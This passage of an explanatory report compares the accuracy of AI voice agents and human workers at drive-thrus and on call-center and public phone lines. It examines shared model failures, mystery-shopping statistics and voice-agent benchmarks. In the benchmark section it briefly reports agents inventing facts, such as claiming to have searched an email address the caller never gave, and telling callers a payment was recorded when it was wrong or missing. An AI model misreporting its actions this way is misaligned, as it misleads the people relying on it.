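Human listeners can also get used to a way of speaking. In Singh's test, listeners aged 20 to 24 who regularly spent time with teenagers made significantly fewer errors on teenagers' speech than those who didn't, though Google's software outperformed both groups. In Huisman's test, parents and carers did no better with unfamiliar children than other adults did. Contact with a group sometimes helps, and knowing the individual customer may help more.

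Employers can take these advantages away. Courts officially encourage reporters to ask for clarification, but Jones and Kalbfeld write that in practice reporters are strongly discouraged from doing so. A cashier whose manager times every car has a similar reason to guess instead of asking.

Voice agents now ask questions and read orders back too, so it is unfair to compare a cashier who does these things with a speech recognizer that doesn't. An agent can ask "With or without sour cream?" on every order, while a tired employee may skip the question. The menu also gives the agent some context, as a limited set of commands probably did for Alexa with deaf users.

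The agent's questions help less if it can't understand the answers, and people beat Whisper at recognizing single words, which customers often answer with. The agent also needs some sign that it may have misheard. If the recognizer gives a confident guess for every word, the agent has to either confirm everything, which slows down every customer, or let some mistakes through. The Dutch tests can't show whether people or software are better at clearing up misunderstandings, because neither could ask questions. A fairer test would have both take an order from the same customers and count how many turns each needed.

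### One model in every branch

A customer may be worse off with a voice agent than with an employee, even if both misunderstand the customer equally often. Someone misunderstood by one cashier can come back on another shift or go to another branch. If the chain uses the same model everywhere, the next attempt may fail for the same reason.

Suppose each of five employees fails on 20% of a customer's requests, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five fail on a given request is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If five branches share a model that always fails on the same fifth of the customer's requests, the chance that all five fail is 20%.

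Both cases are extreme. Employees' errors aren't independent, because some requests are hard for anyone to understand. Suppose a fifth of the customer's requests are hard, and each employee misunderstands 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Each still misunderstands 20% overall, but now all five misunderstand the same request about 6.6% of the time.

| Who takes the five attempts | Each one's failure rate | Chance that all five fail |
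|---|---|---|
| Employees with independent mistakes | 20% | 0.03% |
| Employees who struggle with the same hard requests | 20% | 6.6% |
| One model that always fails on the same requests | 20% | 20% |

A shared model can also do better than the last row, because if it failed when a truck was passing, the next attempt may work. The figure approaches 20% only when failure depends on how the customer says particular words, which is likely with a dialect or a speech impairment.

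Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this kind of pattern outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. They measure it by dividing the rate at which everyone fails a person by the rate that independent mistakes would produce:

H = P(all fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k decision-makers. An H of 1 means no more shared failure than chance would give. In the table, H is about 205 for the employees who struggle with the same requests and 625 for the shared model. Because the formula divides by the failure rates, very accurate systems can still have a high H if their few failures all fall on the same people.

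*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) reports such shared failures among competing commercial speech services from Microsoft, IBM and Google. On about 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 2.7% of the recordings, but all three were wrong on 12.9%. On a larger set of spoken commands, the most accurate service got only 1.9% wrong, and the other two also got about half of those wrong.

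The overlap might only mean that some recordings are bad. Toups and colleagues found some support for this in a set of face photographs, where systems failed together more often when human judges disagreed about the right label. But the systems also failed together on some photographs that most judges labeled the same way.

People's mistakes overlap too, sometimes more than software's. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 images of skin, the dermatologists' mistakes coincided more. The models failed together 8.2 points more often than independent mistakes would predict for the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often for the lightest, while the dermatologists' overlap didn't vary significantly with skin tone. Two doctors looking at photographs are weak evidence about thousands of cashiers listening to orders, but the result shows that shared human mistakes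 need not fall on the same groups as shared machine mistakes.

Prejudice also varies between employers. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of hiring in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. Someone whom one firm treats unfairly may get a fair hearing from another. If every firm used the same model, the worst treatment would disappear, but people the model treated unfairly could no longer turn to a fairer firm.

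*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result for decisions such as hiring and lending. When many firms switch to the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them would use alone. The theorem doesn't carry over directly, because restaurants don't compete for customers in quite the way employers compete for applicants. But independent errors still help a customer who tries several branches. If five employees each fail 25% of requests independently, all five will fail about 0.1% of the time, whereas five branches sharing a model with a 20% failure rate might all fail far more often.

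Using different suppliers may not help much if their systems share parts or were trained on similar recordings. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that companies adapt to their own purposes, had mixed effects, depending on how they adapted it. The nine company systems in Zhang and colleagues' survey of Dutch speakers differed in overall accuracy but had similar strengths and weaknesses across groups. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a test of eleven speech recognition systems, found that systems with similar error rates often failed in different ways, such as on whispered words. However, all eleven made errors on Saudi and Emirati Arabic.

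Switching to a model that works directly on audio may not make the errors more varied either. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) describes a test in which one such model and an ordinary cascade, both built on the same language model, sorted news stories by topic. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of those shared mistakes, the transcription was correct, so the error came from the language model.

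The industry is right that a company can correct a shared model for every branch at once, but the correction may not reach the people whom every system fails. Toups and colleagues followed commercial services for text, images and speech from 2020 to 2022. When a service improved, only about 10% of its gains came from items that its competitors also got wrong, although such items made up 27% of its possible gains.

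Some companies could instead add a backup that makes different mistakes. On the digit recordings, the other two services could have corrected at most about 40% of the most accurate service's errors, and only if the software could tell which service was right. An employee could also be the backup, and can ask the customer a question. But Weng found that, among clips of older speakers, those with more software errors tended to have more human errors too, so employees will also have trouble understanding some of the customers the software hands over.

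## What drive-thru deployments show

Only 6% of restaurants use AI to take customers' orders, according to a 2026 National Restaurant Association report summarized by Restaurant Dive (2026). But many chains are adopting or testing it at the drive-thru, where an employee on a headset can take over if the software gets stuck. The drive-thru is therefore a good place to see how the software does with a human backup. Most of the public evidence comes from the chains and their suppliers, who have a product to promote, and from mystery shoppers at one research firm, Intouch Insight.

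### The chains that tried it and one that won't

McDonald's tested IBM's voice-ordering software for about two years at more than 100 restaurants, then ended the partnership in June 2024. Several TikTok videos had shown the system getting orders wrong. A McDonald's spokesperson still told Fortune (2024) that voice ordering "will be part of our restaurants' future".

*Taco Bell is bringing AI to hundreds of drive-thrus nationwide* (Morris, 2024) reported that the chain had AI at more than 100 locations in 13 states and planned to reach hundreds by the end of the year. Company officials said it had already improved order accuracy. A year later the chain was rethinking its drive-thru strategy, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Restaurant Dive cited. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) reports that the software had taken more than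 two million orders by then, but employees were monitoring nearly every one. Customers who raised their voices at the machine sometimes found that a worker had been listening, and one wondered why the chain used AI at all.

The expansion continued despite the doubts, and by October 2026 Taco Bell had AI at more than 890 drive-thrus, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026). The growth is good evidence that the company thinks the software is profitable but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because a chain can gain from extra sales and easier shifts even if more orders come out wrong.

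Checkers & Rally's has used the technology for longer than most. After an early four-month pilot, the company said the software had completed over 98% of orders with minimal help from restaurant employees and had easily handled various accents, according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Checkers and Rally’s To Put AI Tech in the Drive-Thru*. PYMNTS reported in December that the chain's AI had taken more than 11 million orders in 2026 and could switch between English and Spanish within one order. The company plans to have it at more than 360 drive-thrus by the end of March 2027.

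The company's claim to have halved crew interventions since January is hard to judge without the starting rate. At 1.1 million orders a month, a fall from 20% to 10% of orders would leave crews helping with 110,000 a month, and a fall from 4% to 2% would leave 22,000. If the pilot's 98% had held across the chain, crews would have had very few interventions to halve. Perhaps the wider rollout went worse than the pilot, or perhaps crews gave more help in the pilot than "minimal" suggests.

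McDonald's is returning to AI order-taking. Fortune (2026) reports that it now works with Google on AI and will begin installing a system called ArchIQ in its US restaurants in 2027. ArchIQ takes orders, tracks stock and weighs bags before they leave the window, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). Weighing a bag could catch a forgotten burger. But if the system checks the weight against the recorded order, it won't catch a misheard order, because the kitchen will have packed what the software recorded.

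Chick-fil-A, which is keeping people at the speaker, had the slowest drive-thru of the 13 chains that Intouch Insight timed in 2026 but the second-highest satisfaction rate, according to Daily Voice's *Intouch Insight Releases Annual Drive-Thru Study For 2026* (2026). Its time was 7 minutes 6 seconds, against an average of 5 minutes 24 seconds, and its satisfaction rate was 98%. In the 2025 study, its order accuracy was 87%, the same as the average for all chains.

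### Four rounds of mystery shopping

In the summers of 2025 and 2026, Intouch Insight's shoppers made 165 visits to each of 13 chains, 2,145 in all. Each year they also made 120 visits to restaurants with voice AI, 40 at each of three chains. The firm ran a separate 120-visit test of voice AI in January 2025. On some visits in its 2024 study, shoppers believed they were talking to AI.

| Round | Accurate orders, AI visits | Accurate orders, comparison | Had to repeat, AI visits | Had to repeat, comparison |
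|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 95% | 89% | — | — |
| January 2025 | 83% | 89% | 25% | 22% |
| Summer 2025 | 83% | 87% | 34% | 22% |
| Summer 2026 | 90.8% | 89.3% | nearly 30% | — |

The 2024 comparison, which Intouch Insight used to promote the technology, depends on shoppers correctly guessing whether they had spoken to a machine. The baseline for January 2025 is the previous summer's main study, and the baseline for each of the last two rounds is the main study from the same summer.

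AI was six points ahead in 2024, six and then four points behind in 2025, and one and a half ahead in 2026. Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) advertises the latest change with the words "This year, they led." The sample is too small to support that. For a percentage p measured on n visits, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The AI restaurants got 109 of 120 orders right, or 90.8%. The margin of error is about 5 points either way, so their true rate could easily be anything from 86% to 96%. Two more mistakes would have put them behind. Distinguishing a real difference of 1.5 points from chance would take more than 6,000 visits to each kind of restaurant.

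The sample does support the more modest claim that restaurants with AI are probably not much less accurate than others. It also suggests improvement, since accuracy at AI locations rose from 82.5% in summer 2025 to 90.8%, or ten more correct orders out of 120. If nothing had really changed, a difference that large would turn up about one time in 17. Some of the gain wasn't specific to AI, since accuracy in the main study rose too, by 2.4 points.

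Accuracy differed much less between AI and other visits than between chains. In the main study for 2025, it ranged from 79% at KFC to 96% at the coffee chain Dutch Bros.

Some of the apparent speed advantage also disappeared with a better comparison. In the summer of 2025, service at AI locations was 22 seconds faster than the average for all 13 chains. In 2026, Intouch Insight compared AI locations with ordinary visits to the same three chains, Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's. Total time was 5:14 at the AI locations and 5:15 on the ordinary visits.

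### Accurate orders that customers had to repeat

"Order accuracy" in these studies means that the shopper got the right food, which depends on the kitchen as well as on whoever took the order. In the main study for 2026, 43% of the inaccurate orders had a special request wrong, 13% lacked a condiment the shopper had asked for, and 13% had the wrong main dish. One shopper ordered fries, drove off and found coleslaw in the bag. The order-taker may have misheard, or somebody may have picked up the wrong box. Kitchen mistakes happen whether software or an employee takes the order, so they make the two look closer in accuracy than they are.

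An order can also count as accurate after the customer has had to repeat it. The gap in repeated orders in summer 2025, 34% against 22%, is the clearest result in all four rounds. The margin of error on the 34% is about 8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Shoppers could hear the machine well, with 98% rating the speaker clear compared with 93% in the main study, so the problem was on the machine's side. Intouch Insight (2025) also found that, across the whole study, shoppers who didn't have to repeat anything finished 1 minute 25 seconds sooner on average, though long, complicated orders could cause both the repetition and the delay.

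A year later, accuracy at AI locations had recovered, but customers still had to repeat themselves about as often. The AI was difficult to deal with for 21.7% of shoppers and easy for 63%. Customers therefore still do some of the work needed to reach 90.8% accuracy.

Satisfaction at AI locations fell from 97% of shoppers in 2025 to 94.2% in 2026, while satisfaction in the main study rose from 91% to 93.8%. Intouch Insight had suggested in 2025 that novelty accounted for part of the high score at AI locations. The later figures fit that explanation, but a three-point change among 120 people could easily be chance.

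Mystery shoppers also differ from real customers. In the January 2025 round, they were told to order a main dish, a side and a drink and to ask for one change. They are paid and have to finish the job. A real customer can drive away after the software mishears them three times, and no measure of order accuracy includes unfinished orders.

### When an employee steps in

In summer 2025, the AI took the whole order on 72% of visits to restaurants using it. On another 21%, it started the order and then an employee took over, and on the remaining 7% it only greeted the customer. Orders were right 81% of the time when the AI took them alone and 95% of the time when an employee had taken over.

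Employees' 95% accuracy is impressive because they got the harder orders, mostly stepping in when the AI couldn't handle a special request, answer a question or deal with an item that had run out. But that figure comes from only about 25 visits, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. A couple more wrong orders would have removed most of the difference.

Another reason to expect a difference is that employees step in after noticing a problem, so wrong orders that nobody noticed stay in the group the AI took alone. The burrito order with the unwanted sour cream would be counted there. The comparison can't show that employees are better at taking orders from the start, but it does suggest that orders tend to come out right once somebody has noticed the problem.

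A low intervention rate can therefore mean that the software makes few mistakes or that nobody catches them. The results for each chain in the January 2025 test, reported in Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025), help distinguish the two.

| Chain (40 visits each) | Employee stepped in | Accurate orders | Had to repeat | Found it "easy and smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% | 78% | 20% | 67% |
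| Taco Bell | 30% | 93% | 20% | 57% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 80% | 35% | 23% |

At Bojangles, a chicken chain, staff intervened in one of 40 visits, and nine orders were wrong. Taco Bell had twelve interventions and three wrong orders. Bojangles' accuracy was 11 points below the 89% benchmark, as Intouch Insight pointed out without naming the chain. More of its mistakes than Taco Bell's seem to have reached customers, although The Next Web treated Bojangles' 3% intervention rate as a sign of mature software.

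Bojangles and Taco Bell differed in accuracy by six orders, which chance could just about explain. Their difference in interventions, one against twelve, is much too large to be chance. Wendy's employees stepped in most often, yet a fifth of orders there were still wrong. Taco Bell employees listened to nearly every order, which may have helped, but the chain's menu and kitchens also differ from the others'.

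Shoppers at Bojangles were the most likely to say ordering was easy, even though they received the most wrong orders. When the conversation goes smoothly, customers have no reason to check the bag. At the other chains, problems were often easier to notice while ordering. One shopper's order had five salads on it before a person came on and confirmed that it should be one of each item. Another shopper tried to change an item and kept hearing that it wasn't available, until an employee answered, "We got you, sir."

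In a pilot at Lee's Famous Recipe Chicken, software from Hi Auto, which also supplies Bojangles, completed over 94% of orders on its own with 95% accuracy, compared with an average of 84.4% for human cashiers, according to Intel's *Lee's Famous Reinvents the Drive-Thru*. Intel counts Hi Auto as a partner and has an interest in the product. The 94% is plausible because the software also seldom needed help at Bojangles. The 95% accuracy is 17 points above what mystery shoppers found there. The menus differ, and the pilot may have scored orders as the software entered them, which would leave out kitchen mistakes. The human average is also lower than the 87% to 89% that mystery shoppers found in the last three main studies. A chain comparing suppliers would need both figures from the same restaurants and would need to know who checked the orders.

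### How many orders the AI finished in 2026

In Intouch Insight's 2026 study, the AI finished 77 orders, which is 64% of all 120 visits and 84% of the 92 in which it took part. But PYMNTS, citing QSR Magazine's 2026 Drive-Thru Report, wrote that AI completed only 40% of orders without an employee at the same three chains, double the previous year's rate.

Neither of the firm's percentages is close to 40%. If the rate had doubled to 40%, the 2025 rate would have been 20%, but Intouch Insight reported 72%. The only 2025 figure near 20% is the 21% of orders that the AI handed to an employee, which measures the opposite. QSR Magazine may have used a stricter definition, or someone may have mixed up two columns. Without an explanation, the firm's own counts are the better source, because it ran the visits and readers can check its numbers against one another.

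Put on the same footing, the two years look like this.

| AI finished the order alone | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 120 visits | 72% | 64% |
| Share of visits where the AI took any of the order | 77% | 84% |

The AI finished a larger share of the orders it started, though the increase is small enough to be chance, while the rate on the other measure fell. The AI took no part in the order on 28 visits in 2026, or 23%, compared with 7% in 2025, when it only greeted the customer. Restaurants might have switched the software off during a rush, employees might have answered first, or the list of restaurants using AI might have been out of date. If managers turn the software off when it is struggling, the 84% figure overstates how well it works.

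The 28 visits also affect the accuracy figure. The 90.8% covers all 120 orders, including those that people took from start to finish. Eleven orders were wrong, so the AI's accuracy on the 77 orders it finished alone could be anywhere from 86%, if all eleven were among them, to 100%, if none were. Intouch Insight reported 81% accuracy for AI alone in 2025, but its summary of the 2026 results gives no equivalent figure, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the software.

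### Errors by type of customer

These chains, their suppliers and Intouch Insight have published no error figures broken down by the customer's accent, dialect, age or disability. Intouch Insight reports its main results by chain, time of day, type of menu and how friendly the service was, and its voice-AI results by chain and by whether an employee took over.

Suppliers make claims about accents. Hi Auto's press release on Business Wire lists "diverse accents" among what its technology understands, along with half-sentences and mid-order changes. Checkers & Rally's made a similar claim after its pilot. Neither claim includes an error rate for any accent. General-purpose recognizers differ so much on accented speech that a supplier with good results would have a strong reason to publish them.

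A high average accuracy doesn't rule out a large gap between groups of customers. Suppose 12 of the 120 shoppers in 2026 spoke in a way that the software handles badly, and 5 of their orders came out wrong. The other 108 shoppers would then have had 6 wrong orders. Accuracy would be 58% for the small group and 94% for everyone else, and the average would still be 90.8%. The published results would look the same if this had happened, though nothing suggests that it did.

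It is also not known how typical the shoppers' voices are. Intouch Insight chose its restaurants for broad geographic coverage, which is little evidence that the speakers are typical. People with aphasia or a heavy stutter seem less likely than others to sign up for paid work that involves talking to strangers through a speaker post. If so, the people whom speech software serves worst would be rare in the sample as well as invisible in the results.

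### What a test by speaker would look like

The simplest design would use Intouch Insight's method but recruit shoppers from, say, six groups: speakers of mainstream US English, African American English and Spanish-accented English, people over 75, people who stutter, and people with dysarthria. Everyone would order the same meals, with the same special requests, at the same restaurants and times of day.

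Shoppers should order in their own words, because reading from a script was a weakness in several of the recognition tests. Each shopper could work from pictures of the items, with a crossed-out tub of sour cream for the special request.

The number of visits depends on the size of gap worth finding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

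orders. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is 196. That assumes every order comes from a different person. If each shopper places five orders, the results are partly repeats of the same information. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's orders, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1, or 1.4, to about 275. Sixty shoppers per group with five orders each would be enough. Six groups would then need 1,800 visits, fewer than the 2,145 that Intouch Insight already makes every summer.

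Each shopper would keep the receipt. It shows the order the software recorded, and the food in the bag shows what the kitchen prepared, so the test could separate the software's mistakes from the kitchen's, which "order accuracy" now combines. Shoppers would also record how often they repeated themselves, how long the order took and whether an employee stepped in. They should be allowed to drive away when they would normally give up, and the researcher should count that as a failed order.

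This test would reveal an error gap with AI but not whether employees have the same one. To find out, the same shoppers would have to place the same orders at branches of the same chains where employees take them. Suppose accuracy for mainstream speakers and people who stutter were 92% and 80% with AI, and 90% and 84% with employees. The gap would be 12 points with AI and 6 with employees, so only the extra 6 points would be due to the switch to AI. The second set of visits would bring the total to 3,600, and the test could still reliably detect only an extra gap of about 14 points or more. Detecting one of 6 points would take several times as many visits.

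Chains' own records are a cheaper source of data and cover far more orders than any research firm could place. But chains mostly don't know who is speaking, and guessing a customer's race or disability from a recording would raise its own problems. Language is an exception, because software that switches between English and Spanish has to identify which one the customer is speaking. Checkers & Rally's could therefore count how often its crews step in for each language, using more than a million orders a month.

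## What call centers and public phone lines show

An employee with a headset at a drive-thru can often hear the software make a mistake, but on a phone line there may be no employee listening. Callers also usually want something more important than a food order, such as an unblocked bank card or a missing benefit payment. Phone lines therefore show what happens to an error when no employee is there to catch it.

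### How far replacement has gone

Call centers around the world employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Of the firm's 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, only the latest eight show lower employment than a year earlier. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

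Timing alone can't show that AI caused the decline, but Revelio Labs also compared call center employment with other office and administrative work in middle-income countries. The two used to rise and fall together. After ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, call center employment stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, so a general slump in office hiring can't explain the difference. Companies could still have had other reasons to need fewer call center workers, such as moving customers to apps and websites.

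The economist JC Punongbayan reports in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that contact centers and related businesses in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. Philippine employment can grow while the world total falls. For example, a company that closes a call center in Ohio and sends half the work to Manila lowers the world total and raises the Philippine one. Punongbayan warns that industry totals can't isolate the effect of AI, because hiring might have been faster without it. The wider Philippine outsourcing industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, though he thinks the first target was too ambitious.

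A 5.3% fall is small next to the potential savings. The essay *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 when a person answers and at pennies when an AI does. If software could do the whole job at that price, companies would probably have replaced far more people by now. According to the essay, they haven't because the technology isn't good enough yet and customers strongly prefer people.

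Workers who leave call centers in middle-income countries rarely move up. Revelio Labs found that 10.8% of those who change jobs reach technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

### Job cuts that companies reversed

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice agent. The bank said the software reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The bank reversed the decision in August.

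The Finance Sector Union disagreed, saying in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologized to the 45 employees and let them stay, move within the bank or leave with a payment.

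The original plan looks doubtful even on the bank's figures. Dividing 2,000 calls a week among 45 people gives about nine calls each per working day, or an hour and a half of work at ten minutes a call. Either the calls were very long, or the bank was counting on savings from something else.

The union's account and the bank's could both be accurate. The voice agent may have handled 2,000 calls a week while the total rose for unrelated reasons. Some callers it failed to help may also have rung back, in which case the software created some of the extra work. A bank could check this by counting how many callers phoned again within a few days of speaking to the voice agent. Without that count, a company can wrongly conclude that the voice agent eliminated calls it only delayed.

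The Swedish payments company Klarna also rehired some customer service staff after replacing them with AI, Information Age reports. Its software worked mainly through typed chat, so the case is weak evidence about speech errors. But it suggests that companies can misjudge how much of the job software can do, even when the software doesn't have to recognize speech.

### Why phone calls are harder than food orders

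An ordinary phone line samples sound 8,000 times a second, so it can't carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz. Much of the sound that distinguishes "s" from "f" lies above that limit, which is one reason people say "S as in Sam" when they spell a name over the phone. A speech recognizer on the line lacks the same information.

A television playing in the caller's home can also cause errors. *VAmoS Part Deux* tested fourteen voice-agent setups with simulated customers phoning an electric company about bills and payments. The agents completed 38.7% of calls correctly with no background sound, but only 8.6% with a quiet recording of television news playing behind the caller. Some agents answered the news presenter, and others stopped talking because they took the broadcast for the caller. Street noise did no harm, with 41.4% of calls completed, so the difficulty is other people's speech more than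 noise in general. The researchers had left noise reduction off in at least two setups, so better configuration would probably recover some of the loss. A benefits office should still worry, because many of its callers are retired or disabled and at home during the day.

Context also helps speech recognizers less on the phone. A recognizer that catches only part of "chicken burrito" can narrow the order to the few menu items that fit, but in an account number any digit can follow any other. Payment card numbers include a check digit, so software can detect a single wrong digit, but US Social Security numbers don't have one. Surnames and street names are also hard to recognize because a wrong guess is often another real name.

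### One misheard digit

The electric company in *VAmoS Part Deux* has typical security rules. Before an agent can access a caller's account, the caller must give the account number, a full name and one more detail, such as a postal code. If anything doesn't match, the agent learns only that the check failed and how many attempts remain. After three failures, the system locks.

Suppose a caller reads out an account number and the recognizer transcribes "nine" as "five". The identity check fails, and the automated agent can't reveal which detail was wrong, because a thief could use that information to guess the rest. The caller may suspect the postal code and offer an old one, which adds a second error. On the next attempt, the caller slows down to be clear, and a pause in the middle of the number may lead the agent to cut in too early. After a third failure, the caller can't get any further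 without reaching a person.

People usually fix a recognition error by repeating the misheard word, but here neither the caller nor the system can identify that word. A longer number is also more likely to contain an error. If a recognizer gets each digit wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting a ten-digit number right is (1 − e)¹⁰. The table compares two invented groups of callers, counting only errors in the account number.

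| Digits misheard | Number right on one attempt | Locked out, if each attempt's errors are independent | Locked out, if the same digits fail every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 82% | 0.6% | 18% |
| 6 in 100 | 54% | 10% | 46% |

When errors vary from one attempt to the next, tripling the error rate per digit makes lockouts 16 times as common. The last column is more accurate if an error comes from how the caller pronounces a number.

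*How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, from AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, describes a lockout that affected Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote part of Alaska. Her Social Security payments had stopped after she closed her bank account, and the agency's website locked her out because it didn't recognize her middle initial. She couldn't reach anyone by phone, and the nearest field office was a flight or a six-hour ferry ride away. A senator's office eventually solved the problem. A misheard character would have the same effect, though this lockout didn't involve speech recognition.

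Simple measures can prevent some of these failures. An agent can read the number back before submitting it, which discloses nothing new because the caller has just supplied it. Callers can also type digits on the keypad, which bypasses speech recognition. Neither method helps much with names.

Ray and colleagues found that identity checks were the main obstacle in the failed calls they reviewed. They had instructed every agent to ask for names and email addresses letter by letter, but the agents still got them wrong. In one simulated call, a customer named Mei Patel wanted to exchange a jigsaw puzzle. Before she had given any contact details, Google's agent told her it had looked for an account under a specific email address. When she began to spell her surname, the agent started talking after the first letter, though it eventually found her account.

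### Accents and completed tasks

Most tests of voice systems cover only part of a call. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) groups the tests by what they leave unchecked. Some measure only speech recognition, so they can't show whether customers got what they called for. Others check whether the agent chose the right operation but not whether it went through. The τ-Voice test by Ray and colleagues and *EVA-Bench* check the final state of the customer's account, and both include callers with accents.

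Ray and colleagues also changed one condition at a time in 114 calls to a simulated shop. The callers were synthetic voices, with American accents in the baseline condition and more varied accents in the other.

| Agent | Tasks completed, American accents | Tasks completed, varied accents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 60% |
| xAI | 48% | 30% |

A shop that chose the agent with the smallest gap would have picked Google's, which served callers with varied accents worse than OpenAI's did.

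The voices in the varied set differed in more than accent. One of the five was an American woman in her eighties, and the instructions for another, a man from Dhaka, said he should sound far away. Age and distance could therefore account for part of the loss.

Perfect hearing would not have prevented most of the 91 failed calls that two reviewers examined. They labeled the first serious error in each call. The agent had misheard something in 26, reasoned badly in 29, and made something up in 12. The rest were mostly timeouts, silences and mistakes by the simulated customer. The researchers had picked tasks that text models could complete, so the proportions may differ on other calls.

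Ray and colleagues report that the top τ-Voice score under realistic conditions rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. The best text models score about 85%. The largest jump came from an xAI model that reasons before it answers. Reasoning should reduce the second kind of error in the reviewed calls, but it can't restore a digit that the model misheard. The accent comparison covers only the older models.

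Progress on one test doesn't mean the agents are ready for every phone line. *VAmoS Part Deux*, published five months later, found completion rates from 17.3% to 44.7%. The calls were deliberately hard, each with two to four requests. Agents obeyed the account-security rule in 99.0% of calls but made the right changes to the customer's account in only 54.8%. A call can count as obeying the rule even if the real customer never gets past the identity check.

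None of these tests used recordings of real customers. *DuplexWorld* (2026), another test with simulated callers, lists three that use human audio, but all three measure conversational timing. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), the predecessor of *VAmoS Part Deux*, used 100 banking calls, and its limitations section includes a warning against extending the results to other accents. A better test would have people with a range of accents and speech impairments make the calls, then check each account. The drive-thru test that compared types of speaker would need only small changes to do this.

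### How containment hides failed calls

The containment rate can be misleading. In the simulated calls to the electric company, AI agents transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm ones to a person, so roughly 94% of calls counted as contained, but the agents completed only 29.1% of calls correctly. A manager who saw only the containment rate would think the software was close to replacing the staff.

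The difference would be smaller on an ordinary phone line, because the test calls were unusually difficult and the simulated customers had no instructions to ask for a person. In trial runs on simpler calls with a single request, one agent succeeded in 94 of 112.

Asking callers whether they are satisfied can miss many errors. The simulated customers considered 2,072 calls successful, but the agent had failed in 1,122 of them (54.2%). An agent can say "your payment is recorded" when it has recorded the wrong amount or nothing at all. The customer may find out only when a late fee arrives.

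Containment can also conceal an error gap. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 callers each.

| Outcome | Group the software understands well | Group it understands badly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solved the problem | 750 | 450 |
| Caller gave up or got a wrong answer | 50 | 350 |
| Caller reached an employee | 200 | 200 |
| Containment rate | 80% | 80% |

In practice, the second group's containment rate could be higher than the first's. On many lines, callers reach a person by saying a word such as "agent" or "representative", and recognizers do badly on isolated words. If only 100 of the 200 callers in the second group who tried to reach a person were understood, the other 100 would have to give up, and the group's containment rate would rise to 90%.

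Companies have a reason to like this measure because each contained call saves the $2 to $10 an employee would have cost, whether or not the caller got help. The saving disappears if the caller calls back and reaches a person, so a company that tracked repeat calls would have some incentive to solve the problem the first time.

### The Social Security phone line

In April 2025, the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, put a voice agent on its national phone line. It can answer 74 common questions, and callers can say "agent" to ask for a person.

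The Social Security Administration's inspector general audited the phone line at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. According to SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), the agency served 68 million callers in the year to September 2025, up 65%. This figure counts calls handled by either an employee or the automated system.

The audit's figures give a rough split between employees and automation. Employees answered 9.3 million callers who had waited on hold and called back another 23.8 million, about 33 million in all. Automation handled the other 35 million, or about 2.9 million a month. The year before, the total was about 41 million and automation handled some 300,000 calls a month, which left nearly 38 million for employees. Employees therefore served roughly 12% fewer callers, and automation accounts for the whole increase in the total.

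The automated total may be too high because, until April 2025, the agency counted each automated response and so could count one call several times. AARP reports that by September, automation was handling 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls a month.

The agency knows less about whether those callers got help. In its post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but callers who spoke only to the automated system don't get the survey. The agency also reviews transcripts of automated calls and collects comments through its website, but the website is a poor way to reach people who phone because they don't use websites.

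AARP called the line about 25 times. On one call, the tester asked how to estimate a benefit. The voice agent recommended the website and added, "If you're finished, feel free to hang up." The tester asked again and got the same recommendation and invitation. A caller who hung up at that point would look much like a satisfied one in the agency's records. The audit counts a call as abandoned only if the caller was already waiting for an employee, so it leaves out people who give up on the voice agent.

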